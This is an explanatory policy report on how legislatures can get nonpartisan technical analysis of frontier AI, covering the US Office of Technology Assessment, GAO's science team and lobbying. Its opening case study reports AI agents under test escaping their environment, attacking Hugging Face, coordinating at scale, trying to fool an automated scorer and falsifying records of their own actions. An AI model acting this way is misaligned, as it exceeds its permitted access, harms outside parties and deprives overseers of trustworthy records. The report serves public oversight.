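# Nonpartisan technical analysis for legislatures that oversee frontier AI

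## Why does a legislature need its own technical analysis of frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the handful of companies that develop them. Legislatures write the law on frontier AI and oversee how ministers, agencies and companies use the powers and freedoms that the law leaves them. Committees do most of this oversight, through hearings, letters and demands for documents. Lawmaking and oversight both depend on technical claims, such as that a safeguard works or that a proposed test would catch a dangerous model. Few legislators can judge such claims themselves, and the people who make them usually have a stake in the outcome.

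A legislature can get its own technical help in two ways, which it can combine. One is a central research service, a permanent nonpartisan staff that works for all parties and committees. The US Congress has the Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office, and until 1995 it also had an Office of Technology Assessment. The other is distributed expertise, meaning specialists whom individual committees and members' offices employ or host. Some of these specialists are fellows who serve limited terms and are often paid by organizations outside the legislature.

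A staff is nonpartisan if it hires without regard to party and serves all parties on the same terms, even when its findings favour one side. For example, a nonpartisan analyst may conclude that a company's safeguard failed, which helps those who want stricter rules.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps without a person directing each one.) OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), reports that the models were undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation with reduced safeguards, and that they also compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems.

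A legislator who wants to respond to the AI attack on Hugging Face needs to know what happened, how sure anyone can be of it, and what a proposed rule would have changed. Establishing what happened took weeks. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected. It did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July, so for a week even OpenAI could not have told a committee whose agents had carried out the attack.

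The fullest outside account came on 26 August from METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

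On 29 July Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to their test in Hugging Face's datasets. Four weeks later, METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce answers and had attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The change in explanation matters to anyone drafting a rule, because a developer could respond to a search for answers by moving them. The agents also experimented on a small scale with falsifying the records of their own actions, and an inspector or auditor would depend on those records.

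A legislator can be more confident in the later version than in the first, within limits that METR itself set out. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in all. OpenAI chose the dates in scope and could redact any non-public information, although METR reported that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where it said so. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledged that it needs good working relations with AI companies, and that its wish not to deter other developers from inviting investigators had affected its judgement calls in drafting. It stood by its findings. Greenblatt (2026), in a post under the same title, lists what the agreement left out: how well the safeguards worked, how far the compromise extended, and whether OpenAI's planned remedies were any good. The investigators also did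 not check OpenAI's own report, which they had not seen before publication.

Those omissions include much of what a legislator would need to answer the question about rules. For example, several proposals in Congress include a duty to report incidents. A company can report only what it has noticed, and OpenAI noticed a week late. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. A reporting duty might therefore have changed a good deal if it covered those signs, but very little if it covered only a confirmed breach of somebody else's systems.

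A legislature might also consider requiring companies to use the same safeguards in internal tests as in public products. OpenAI claims in its technical report that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. If that is right, the requirement seems effective and easy to comply with. But the outside investigators had no mandate to test the claim.

A power to halt a model is harder still to assess. Anthropic, a rival developer, has circulated a draft federal bill under which the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of causing over $1 billion of damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The law firm Baker Botts observes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that no incident the leading laboratories have disclosed caused harm on that scale. Someone has to make the technical judgement of whether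 anyone could have foreseen such a risk in early July.

### What a committee gets when it asks the executive

On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the UK House of Commons' Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the Minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, about the attack. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what the government thought the attack implied for the UK's AI safety framework. She also asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether the minister considered them adequate. She wanted to know what the government had discussed with developers about systems that bypass controls, and how confident it was in their testing before release. Her last question was whether voluntary commitments were still enough or the government was considering statutory ones. She asked for a reply by 18 September.

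These are reasonable questions, but the answers would mostly be the government's opinion. The committee would learn how much confidence a minister has in the tests that companies run on their own models. It would still need someone outside the minister's department to tell it whether that confidence was well founded. Onwurah also raised a conflict of interest involving Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. He had taken a global lobbying role with Anthropic while intending to go on chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it connected with AI.

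Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test frontier models, and companies let them examine some models before release. No parliamentary library has that kind of access, and a legislature should not ignore what they find. But both bodies answer to ministers or to the president, who decide what legislators see and when.

In Britain, the difficulty has been arranging a meeting. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to the institute's director that his committee had asked for a meeting in July and waited almost two months for a response. The institute then proposed a date in the recess, when members would be away.

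The American centre has had a worse year. In June, administration officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Gizmodo. Legislators of both parties objected. Republican Senator Ted Budd asked for publication to resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and a Democratic congressman, Khanna (2026), wrote to the Commerce Secretary in August about the halt and the lack of a permanent head. The halt was still in force in November, when the Associated Press reported on the centre (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had an acting director and $10 million a year. Two former officials said that the administration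 had asked its officials to report informally to a White House office. The AP puts the centre's budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it closer to a sixth, with less than a third of the staff.

Congress could fix some of this by statute. In June, a House committee advanced a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). That might make its budget more stable, but the president's appointees would run the centre as long as it remained in the Commerce Department.

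A legislature sometimes needs to examine the executive's own conduct. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone, then negotiated with the department out of public view for eighteen days. In a letter of 3 August (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), five Democratic senators called this a "black-box" process and asked which officials judge a model's risk, by what standards, and whether independent experts could take part. Congress had delegated the export-control power that the department used, and senators had to write to six officials to find out how the administration was using it.

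### What the companies supply

The developers hold the rest of the evidence: the models, the logs and the staff who understand them. They also pay lobbyists to explain it to legislators. Between July and September 2026, Nvidia, which makes AI chips, reported spending $2.15 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a company record for a quarter, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Together that is about $5.8 million, more than twice what the federal testing centre has to spend in three months. A watchdog group puts the total higher, at $7.5 million. Nvidia files under a different accounting rule, so its figure is not exactly comparable with the other two.

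Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Older firms spend far more, though their lobbying also covers many issues besides AI. Meta spent $26 million in 2025 and Google $16.5 million, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) puts Washington lobbyists' earnings from AI-related work that year at almost $130 million. Fortune (2026) reported in April that six technology companies together employed 307 lobbyists, more than one for every two members of Congress.

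Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that a declared lobbying expense does not show that a company got what it wanted, and that a subject on a lobbying form does not reveal which side the company took. The companies also disagree with one another. OpenAI wants mandatory national safety requirements with industry-led standards, Anthropic wants independent evaluators inside companies and a slower pace, and Nvidia rejects the slowdown. Legislators still cannot learn enough just by letting these rivals correct one another. The New Republic argues that Congress has plenty of advice but too little capacity to tell which claims are true and which nobody can yet settle. Rivals also correct one another only where their interests diverge, so the legislature hears no correction on a point where the developers agree or where only one of them has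 the logs.

Companies also supply draft legislation. Baker Botts explains that the framework behind the Anthropic draft would cover only developers that build very large models and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* reports that the draft would let a laboratory pay its own evaluators if the payment does not affect their independence. These may be sound choices, but a member who receives such a draft still needs someone to work out which developers fall below the thresholds and what "independence" would mean in practice.

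Congress's newest arrangement for emergencies relies on the same people. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a cross-party House caucus that plans to use members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community to assess the causes of AI incidents.

### Five kinds of help

"Technical analysis" covers work that ranges from a phone call to a research project. The times below are rough guides.

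| Kind of help | Example from the Hugging Face case | Time | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer | What is an AI agent, and who was running these? | Hours to days | A generalist who follows the field and knows whom to ring |
| Comments on a bill | Would this definition of an "incident" have covered the early warning signs? | Days to weeks | Technical knowledge and experience of drafting law |
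| Full technology assessment | How can developers contain models under test, how reliably and at what cost? | Six months or more | A team from several disciplines, with outside reviewers |
| Horizon scanning | Which failures might come next that nobody has asked about? | Continuous | Breadth, and contacts among researchers |
| Hands-on testing | Would OpenAI's production guardrails have caught the attack? | Weeks to months | Research engineers, computing power, access to models and records |

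Most demand for technical analysis starts with legislators needing a quick answer. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that congressional staff come to him knowing little more than that their boss wants to do something on AI. In April, a House subcommittee put its questions to a roundtable of company executives, academics and policy advocates. AP reported that one member asked whether the AI race might be engineering "our own destruction". A think-tank president said he did not think so, but added that the government should fund research because "we need to know a lot more about how the models work". If the members had had their own technical adviser, that person could at least have told them beforehand which of their questions could be answered.

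Comments on a bill have to arrive before the vote, and an assessment takes too long to meet that deadline. The text can also be long. One draft framework for frontier models, which two House members released in June, runs to nearly 270 pages. Germany's parliament, which has a technology assessment office, had a study of generative AI six months after the launch of ChatGPT, and Transformer counts it among the first of its kind anywhere. Six months is quick for such a study, but a lot can change in this field in that time. Between April and October 2026, for example, the American testing centre lost two directors, stopped publishing and changed its name.

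Horizon scanning is easy to do superficially. APPG AI's *AI Horizon Scanning* (2026) records a two-hour evidence session under that title, which a group of British parliamentarians with an interest in AI held in the House of Lords in January 2026. An outside organisation, the Big Innovation Centre, ran the secretariat, and one of those giving evidence chairs an AI company. A session like that can alert members to a subject, but a proper scan needs someone to review the list of expected developments every few months and remove those that did not happen.

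Hands-on testing is the most expensive of the five, and the one a legislature is least likely to manage alone. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation of an incident like this one could take weeks or months and would need deep access to the developer's systems. In METR's shorter inquiry, the investigators had about 1,300 agent transcripts to review, each so long that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Until their third visit, they thought a term that recurred in the messages referred to a phase of the agents' project, but it was an agent's name. The Democrats who won both houses of Congress in November 2026 have promised investigations and subpoenas. A committee could subpoena records like these, but it would need people who can interpret them.

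## How did the US Office of Technology Assessment work, and why was it closed?

For just over two decades, Congress had its own office for interpreting technical evidence, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). OTA received its first funding in fiscal 1974 and studied subjects from mammograms to nuclear waste. Congress stopped funding it in 1995, and anyone who proposes a similar office for frontier AI will hear the same objections that were raised against OTA.

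### The Act and the office it created

Legislators in the 1960s had much the same complaint as those who now deal with AI companies. Senator Edward Bartlett said in 1963 that committees were taking expert advice from the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money if Congress approved it. In 1972 Representative Chuck Mosher told the House that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the expertise of the executive agencies. The Congressional Research Service's history of the agency, *The Office of Technology Assessment*, records both speeches. Sceptics replied that Congress already had a research service and an accounting office, which might do the work for less. Congress created the office in 1972 despite this objection, but opponents later raised it again.

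*The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* put a Technology Assessment Board in charge of the office's policies. Its voting members were six senators and six representatives, split equally between the majority and minority parties in each chamber. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate with each new Congress. The Board appointed a director for a six-year term but could dismiss him sooner. It could subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote, and executive agencies had to give OTA information on request. The Act also let OTA hire outside people and firms but barred it from running its own laboratories or test facilities.

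A committee chair or the Board could request a study, and the director could start one after consulting the Board. A chair could act on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. An ordinary member of Congress had no right to request a study.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the 1967 bill proposed a Board of five people, all of them members of the public. A 1970 bill gave the public seven of 13 seats, and the final Act gave them none. Instead, the public got ten seats on an advisory council, which reviewed OTA's work if the Board asked it to. Emilio Daddario, who had introduced the first bill, said in 1977 that Congress had devised the council in a hurry and never properly defined its role.

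OTA was small. Its appropriation grew from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to $21.3 million in fiscal 1995, or about $33 million in 2019 dollars. Congress capped the staff at 130 from fiscal 1978 and at 143 from fiscal 1985. (OTA reported totals of around 200 in the early 1990s, but the Congressional Research Service thinks OTA had probably begun to count contractors.) OTA produced about 750 publications, including background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments.

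That comes to about 34 publications a year. The last full budget works out to roughly $600,000 per publication, or nearly $1 million in 2019 dollars. This average is crude because it counts a short workshop record the same as a book-length assessment, which must have cost much more. Contracts were contentious from early on. In 1979 Senate appropriators asked about allegations that many had run over budget or past their deadlines. OTA answered that it brought contractors in early to help decide what a study should cover, and then had to change their contracts as the plan changed.

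### One study from request to release

In spring 1979 the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs was considering an anti-terrorism bill that would have made manufacturers put two kinds of marker, called taggants, in explosives and gunpowder. Identification taggants were colour-coded plastic chips, almost too small to see, that would survive an explosion. Investigators could pick them out of the debris, read the code and get a list of the last legal buyers of that batch. Detection taggants would give off a faint vapour that a machine at an airport could detect before a bomb exploded.

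Abe Ribicoff, the committee's Democratic chairman, and Jacob Javits, a Republican, wrote on 7 May to Morris Udall, who chaired OTA's Board. They asked whether taggants were safe to make and handle, whether they survived a blast, whether they would help the police, what they would cost, what would happen if the law exempted some explosives, and what the alternatives were. They gave OTA until 6 August because they wanted to pass the bill promptly.

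The resulting report, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Taggants in Explosives* (1980), describes the team's method. Peter Sharfman, an OTA manager, directed the project, and the principal investigator came from a contractor, Science Applications. They reduced the letter to four questions: do taggants work, are they safe, what would they cost, and how useful would they be? Cost and usefulness would not matter if taggants failed or made explosives unstable. The team therefore judged the existing technology first, then estimated costs and benefits assuming that the developers would fix the remaining problems.

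A panel of 20 outsiders, chaired by the dean of Berkeley's law school, advised the team. It included weapons scientists and people from four makers of explosives or gunpowder, a copper company, the National Rifle Association, the FBI, the New York police, an airport and the airline pilots' union. Most of the organisations likely to fight over the bill therefore had a member on the panel. The panel criticised the work throughout but did not have to endorse it, and OTA took full responsibility for the text.

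With so little time, the staff mostly reviewed existing research and interviewed manufacturers, miners, police and experts on terrorism. They also posted a questionnaire to about 950 police chiefs, but only about 15 per cent replied, and the covering note had misdescribed what an identification taggant would reveal. OTA acknowledged both flaws in its report and used the answers cautiously. The existing evidence on whether investigators could find the chips after a real explosion was too contradictory to use, so OTA planned and supervised a few tests of its own on bombed cars. It could do this even though the Act kept it from owning a test site.

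The report came out in April 1980, eleven months after the request and eight months late. According to a notice in *Taggants in Explosives*, the Board approved its release but did not necessarily share its views.

### What OTA found about taggants

Manufacturers and their allies opposed the bill, arguing that testing was unfinished, that a foreign substance might make explosives dangerous, that the scheme would cost far too much, and that it would catch few bombers. Supporters replied that taggants were inert and affordable, and that the police had few other ways to solve or prevent bombings.

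Each side was right about the safety of some products. The Office of Technology Assessment found good reason to presume that the identification chips were safe in dynamite, gels, slurries, emulsions and black powder, though it wanted more tests before the chips became compulsory. But at high temperatures and concentrations, the chips reacted with one brand of smokeless powder and one booster explosive. The team concluded that manufacturers could not safely add the chips to those two products until the problem was resolved. There was hardly any safety evidence on detection taggants.

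The estimates of cost depended mostly on how Congress wrote the law:

| Programme | How often the code changes | Blasting agents included? | Detection machines | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level | Yearly for each product | No | 800 | $30 million |
| Baseline | Every shift | No | 1,500 | $45 million |
| High-level | Every 10,000-pound batch | Yes | 5,000 | $268 million |

Americans used 4 billion pounds of explosives each year, of which 3.4 billion were blasting agents, mostly a cheap mixture of ammonium nitrate and fuel oil. The industry read the bill as covering blasting agents, but the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF), which was developing taggants and would have run the scheme, planned to leave them out. OTA identified this as one reason why the two sides' cost estimates were so far apart. A senator who had heard only the two totals might have assumed that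 somebody was exaggerating. The bill's drafters could have resolved the ambiguity with one sentence saying whether blasting agents were covered.

OTA could not say how many bombings taggants would prevent or solve, because the records were poor and only one case involving taggants had reached court. It judged that they would help against most bombers, with some doubt about the most skilled. Almost all the explosives specialists expected criminals to get round the system, for example by using untagged blasting agents, while almost all the police and terrorism experts thought most bombers would not bother. OTA agreed with the police and terrorism experts. It compared taggants to the screening of air passengers, which had stopped hijackings with smuggled weapons even though there were ways to evade it. OTA printed the industry's objection next to its own view.

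The report ended with three options, which it said were in no order of preference. Congress could require taggants immediately, with a procedure for deciding when they were ready. It could delay the law and encourage ATF to finish the research. Or it could drop the idea and ask the executive branch to look for other ways to catch bombers. OTA warned that, under the first option, ATF's parent department might be the wrong body to decide when taggants were ready, because ATF had helped develop them.

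### What Congress did with the report

Congress did not require taggants. In October 1980 a House appropriations subcommittee also voted to bar ATF from spending more on tagging research, according to ATF's *Progress Report* on a later study. Versions of the ban reappeared in spending laws until fiscal 1993, and ATF spent nothing on such research from 1979 until Congress ordered a new study in 1996.

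The New Republic presents this as a success for OTA because Congress reached the decision the manufacturers wanted without having to take their word for it. That seems right about the refusal to require taggants, since OTA had confirmed a safety problem. The ban on research is harder to defend in the same way. None of the three options involved forbidding research, and OTA's main complaint was that there had been too little of it. The ban kept ATF from answering the questions that the report had left open.

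Later evidence suggests that those questions were worth pursuing. Switzerland made taggants compulsory in 1980. In *Containing the Threat from Illegal Bombings* (1998), the National Research Council reports that between 1984 and 1994 the Swiss solved 44 per cent of bombings in which they recovered taggants and 16 per cent of the others. Taggants may not explain the whole difference, since police probably search hardest after the worst bombings. The council also cautioned that Switzerland had few manufacturers and no mines, and that even there manufacturers had found it too difficult to change the code for every batch. In the United States, taggants from a trial programme helped to convict a man for a fatal truck bombing in Baltimore in 1979, and the prosecutor credited them with much of the success.

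### Lie detectors

OTA's 1983 polygraph study had a more direct effect. The Reagan administration wanted to expand the use of lie detectors to identify people leaking classified information, and Congress asked OTA whether the machines worked. OTA concluded that a polygraph could detect signs of stress but could not reliably distinguish stress caused by lying from stress caused by some other anxiety. The New Republic reports that Congress placed a temporary moratorium on the expansion while it considered the evidence. A few years later, Congress drew on the same findings for the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which restricted private employers' use of polygraphs.

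This study was easier than the one on taggants because the proposal depended on a single question about an existing machine, and the answer counted against it. Congress had also halted the policy first, which gave it time to use the findings.

### The missile defence paper

OTA's most damaging dispute was over a 1984 paper on President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shield the country from ballistic missiles, partly with weapons in space. Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became Secretary of Defense, wrote the paper. Rush Holt, a physicist and former congressman, said in 2016 that OTA had found it "pretty clear" that the technology would not work as claimed, and had said so.

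The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, attacked the paper the same year. It accused at least one OTA division of putting the political aim of discrediting the programme ahead of balanced analysis, and alleged that the paper disclosed highly sensitive information. Much of the Congressional Research Service's record of the dispute comes from Heritage's account, so that record needs some care. Experts from the Pentagon office that ran the programme and from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory questioned the paper's technical accuracy. OTA's director, John Gibbons, asked three outside analysts to review the paper, and they praised it and told him not to withdraw it. Heritage described the three as unsympathetic to missile defence.

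Neither group of reviewers was well placed to settle the matter, because the Pentagon's experts were defending their own programme and OTA's own director had picked the others. To support its charge about motive, Heritage pointed out that some OTA staff opposed the initiative. This is weak evidence, because someone who studies a plan and concludes it will fail is likely to oppose it. In the same paper, Heritage called OTA's quality controls as careful as those of its sister agencies. It was most worried about work that the Board had neither requested nor reviewed.

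But the suspicion lasted, and four years later Senator Jesse Helms said OTA had been "obsessed" with proving the initiative wrong and had given up any pretence of objectivity.

### The closure in 1995

Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994. The new House never formally appointed its members to OTA's Board, and the senators on the Board continued without them. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee on Congress's own budget, proposed abolishing the office as part of what he called "legislative rightsizing". The House committee wrote in its report that the Congressional Research Service or the General Accounting Office could take over any work worth keeping, and that the National Academy of Sciences, universities and private institutions could supply the rest.

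Some Republicans resisted closing OTA. Amo Houghton proposed moving most of its money and analysts to the Congressional Research Service, and Henry Hyde told the House that this would cut the budget from $22 million to $15 million and remove 50 of 190 jobs without losing the function. Sources disagree on what happened next. A Senate report says that the House adopted a transfer, while the Congressional Research Service says that Houghton's amendment failed. The Senate committee opposed a merger because it believed the two bodies worked so differently that combining them would harm the research service. The U.S. Code (2002) dates the law that ended the office to 19 November 1995. Congress provided $3.6 million to shut it down.

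Critics had been building a case against OTA since the late 1970s, and parts of it were sound.

The best-supported criticism of OTA is that it was slow. Participants in a 2018 Georgetown workshop recalled that full reports could take 18 months or more, partly because of peer review. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, complained in 2001 that they too often came well after Congress had made its decision. The taggants report took almost four times as long as the senators had allowed, although it still came out six months before the vote to stop the research. OTA tried to compensate with briefings, testimony and short memoranda, but early critics said it produced too many short pieces, and later critics said it produced too many long ones. Slow reports could still be useful years later. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, members of Congress used a 1993 OTA study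 of biological weapons, six years after Congress had closed the office. A slow report on frontier AI would be less likely to stay useful, since an 18-month study of particular models might describe products that their makers had already withdrawn.

Packard's main argument was duplication. Both of the other agencies had scientists, he said, and they could "do the same thing as OTA". Senator Jim Sasser had told OTA in 1979 that colleagues kept raising this objection with him, a year after a House subcommittee had investigated and decided that no other part of Congress could do OTA's work. The agencies did cover some of the same subjects. But after OTA closed, the accounting office produced no technology assessments for seven years, which is evidence against the claim that others were already doing the job. It produced its first in 2002, after Congress told it to try one, and had completed 16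 by 2019, a total that is not comparable with OTA's 750 publications of all sizes. Congress also turned to the National Academies more often for a short while, then went back to using them as it had before. They were an imperfect substitute, partly because, as Jon Peha of Carnegie Mellon University pointed out in 2006, they usually try to agree on a recommendation, while many members of Congress want the options and the arguments for each.

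OTA's critics also said that it served a narrow group, and Congress had written that limit into the Act by allowing only committee chairs, the Board and the director to request studies. Republicans ran the Senate and its committees from 1981 to 1987, but Democrats held the House from OTA's creation until January 1995, so until OTA's last year every House chair who could request a study was a Democrat. The Board had equal numbers from each party, which gave Republicans a say in policy, but seats for three Republican representatives did little for the rest of their party in the House. When Republicans took over the House in 1995, few of their members there could have thought of OTA as working for them, and the Democratic chairs who had used it most had just lost their power to protect it.

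It is harder to establish that OTA was hostile to Republican aims. Donald Lambro, a Washington Times reporter, wrote in 1980 that its studies followed the interests and opinions of the Democratic senator Ted Kennedy. His claim and the missile defence paper make up most of the specific evidence in the Congressional Research Service history. The taggants report does not suggest such hostility, since it gave the gunpowder makers and the gun lobby their best argument. Packard himself told the House that OTA had "done a good job" and employed good professionals. Still, a 2004 article in The New Atlantis called the belief that OTA was biased the most important reason Republicans opposed bringing it back. An office that depends on both parties for its money can be closed because one party believes it is biased, whether or not it is. Richard Sclove, who wrote about OTA for the Wilson Center, made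 the subtler criticism that choosing what to study and which effects to count always involves values, and that OTA's neutral manner could hide this.

The last motive had little to do with the quality of OTA's work. The new majority had promised a smaller government, and Congress's own spending was an obvious place to start. Houghton's plan would have saved about a third of OTA's budget and kept the analysts, but Congress preferred to close an entire agency, which saved another $15 million a year and was a more visible cut. Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so the office still exists in law but has no staff or money.

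## What do the US Congress's existing research services offer on AI?

The two agencies that were supposed to take over OTA's work, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the Congressional Research Service (CRS), both now work on AI. GAO audits federal agencies for Congress, and CRS, part of the Library of Congress, answers questions from members and committees. GAO had no dedicated science and technology team until 2019, and House appropriators have since twice proposed deep cuts to GAO's budget.

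### GAO's science and technology team

GAO created its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team (STAA) in January 2019, after the appropriators who set its budget encouraged it to (GAO 2019). The team began with 49 people and had 98 a year later. By the end of fiscal 2024 it had 166, according to GAO's progress report to Congress, *Science and Technology* (2025), and GAO planned to reach 175 by the end of fiscal 2025 if it got the money. GAO as a whole has shrunk since, so the team may not have reached that size. GAO's latest budget table does not list the team separately.

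STAA has more staff than OTA did under its cap of 143, but it does more than assess technology. It also audits federal science programmes, and in 2024 its specialists helped with 212 reports from across GAO. Its staff hold 42 doctorates, and the fields GAO highlights include microbiology, materials chemistry, nuclear physics and aerospace engineering. Probably only a few of the staff could examine a frontier model in detail. The most likely candidates work in STAA's Innovation Lab, which has 15 people, including eight data scientists, but the lab spends much of its time building software for GAO's auditors.

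OTA took requests only from committee chairs and its own Board. GAO puts studies required by law first, then requests from committee leaders, then requests from other members. It gives a committee's chair and its senior minority member equal priority. Dodaro told senators in *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* that GAO had received an average of 627 new requests and mandates a year over four years. With that many requests, a member who leads no committee has little chance of getting a full study, though GAO will still give that member quick advice.

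GAO can also start a study on its own initiative. Such studies use at most 5 per cent of the agency's resources, but STAA says it often begins technology assessments this way so that one study can serve several committees. Its 2023 assessment of fusion energy, for example, was for four committees and eight individual members who had expressed interest. Frontier AI falls within the remit of the commerce, defence, science and intelligence committees, and GAO can study it for all of them without waiting for any one chair to request it.

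### From request to published assessment

A team of scientists and policy analysts decides what the study will cover, then reads the research and interviews people in companies, universities and agencies. The National Academies, a private body that advises the government on science, help GAO find outside experts. GAO checks the draft's facts internally and sends it to the federal agencies concerned and to outside reviewers chosen to balance industry, academia, government and nongovernmental groups. GAO published a handbook on these methods in 2021, after a year of public comment.

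Like OTA, STAA usually gives lawmakers options without recommending one. Its assessment of regenerative medicine included 11 options, and its assessment of AI in forecasting storms, floods and wildfires included five. The Polaris Council, an advisory group of 23 senior figures from academia, industry and civil society, persuaded STAA to make its options more specific and to name who could carry out each one.

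A full assessment usually takes a year or more. STAA published 32 of them between 2019 and February 2025, including six in 2024. It has tried to speed up by writing shorter assessments, and its first two on generative AI used a question-and-answer format.

GAO has been quicker when the question was narrow. In 2023, it bought 12 prenatal vitamin products and paid an accredited laboratory to check whether they contained what their labels claimed. In 11 of the 12, the amount of at least one nutrient differed from the label. The study took less than nine months. GAO could test developers' claims about publicly sold AI models in much the same way, by buying access and hiring testers. But this would not have helped much with the attack on Hugging Face, because no customer could have bought access to the agents that OpenAI was testing.

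### Two-page summaries and quick advice

Few congressional staff have time for a long assessment, so STAA writes two-page summaries called Science & Tech Spotlights, which take about three months to produce. It issued 53 between 2019 and early 2025, including five on AI.

A two-page Spotlight on deepfakes from March 2024 explains that detection software looks for odd facial movements or traces of editing, and that such software had limited success outside the laboratory. It also describes ways to mark genuine media, such as digital watermarks, and warns that a false video can keep spreading after someone has exposed it. A staffer who read it would know to be suspicious of a bill that relied on detection alone, but would not learn how often a particular company's detector failed, the kind of detail that negotiations over the bill's text would depend on.

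A staffer can ask GAO's Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team (STAA) for a technical consultation. STAA gave more than 90 of these in 2024, to over a dozen committees and more than 20 members or their staff. GAO counts over 67 consultations on AI in 2023 and 2024. In July 2024, its experts commented on a draft AI bill for a committee chair in less than 24 hours. They also advised one committee's staff for six months, sometimes at a day's notice, while it prepared several AI bills. GAO has also helped staff prepare for hearings by briefing them and drafting questions for witnesses, and in 2024 it suggested outside experts for a House roundtable on AI.

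This is close to what the congressional staff who call think tanks seem to want, and GAO has been advertising it. Its chief scientist holds weekly office hours in a House office building, according to GAO's *As Technology Reshapes the World, We Keep Congress Informed* (2025). In 2024, senior GAO officials also contacted more than 150 members who did not lead a committee.

It is hard to tell whether use is still growing. GAO as a whole counted over 1,100 instances of quick help in fiscal 2024 and 560 in the first half of fiscal 2025. A year later its acting head, Orice Williams Brown, reported just over 640, apparently for all of fiscal 2025, and gave no reason for the fall (Brown 2026, *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*). Demand can hardly have collapsed in six months, but GAO only began counting such help in 2024 and may have changed what it counts, or its staff may have had less time.

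### What GAO has established about generative AI

GAO has published three assessments of generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other content. The first, from June 2024, explains how the technology differs from earlier AI and what businesses use it for.

The second, in October 2024, is the most relevant to a legislator writing safety rules. GAO reviewed the research and interviewed leading developers about how they train, test and release models. It reported that developers commonly run benchmark tests and have teams attack a model before release to find its weaknesses. The developers acknowledged that their models still made mistakes and that malicious users could trick the models into ignoring their instructions. GAO learned much less about the training data because companies mostly keep that private.

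The third, from April 2025, covers effects on the environment and on people. GAO found that companies generally did not publish details of their models' energy and water use. It named several risks to people, including unsafe systems and loss of privacy, but concluded that it could say little about them with certainty, partly because private developers withheld key technical information.

So GAO acknowledged that it depended on companies for the facts that matter most. The assessments describe developers' safety practices, but GAO did not rerun the tests to find out how well those practices worked. A member could use the October 2024 assessment to ask a company what its testers had tried and found, but would need other evidence to judge the answer. GAO met the same obstacle in a study of facial recognition and similar technologies, noting that private companies might not share performance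 information unless required to.

None of the three assessments is a study of loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, or of how well a model can carry out a cyberattack by itself. All three appeared more than a year before the attack on Hugging Face. Brown lists 44 technology assessments that GAO has finished or begun since 2019, eight of them with AI in the title. Those eight are the three on generative AI, three on medicine, one on natural hazards and one on AI for cybersecurity. The cybersecurity assessment might deal with attacks by AI agents, although its title sounds more like a study of defence.

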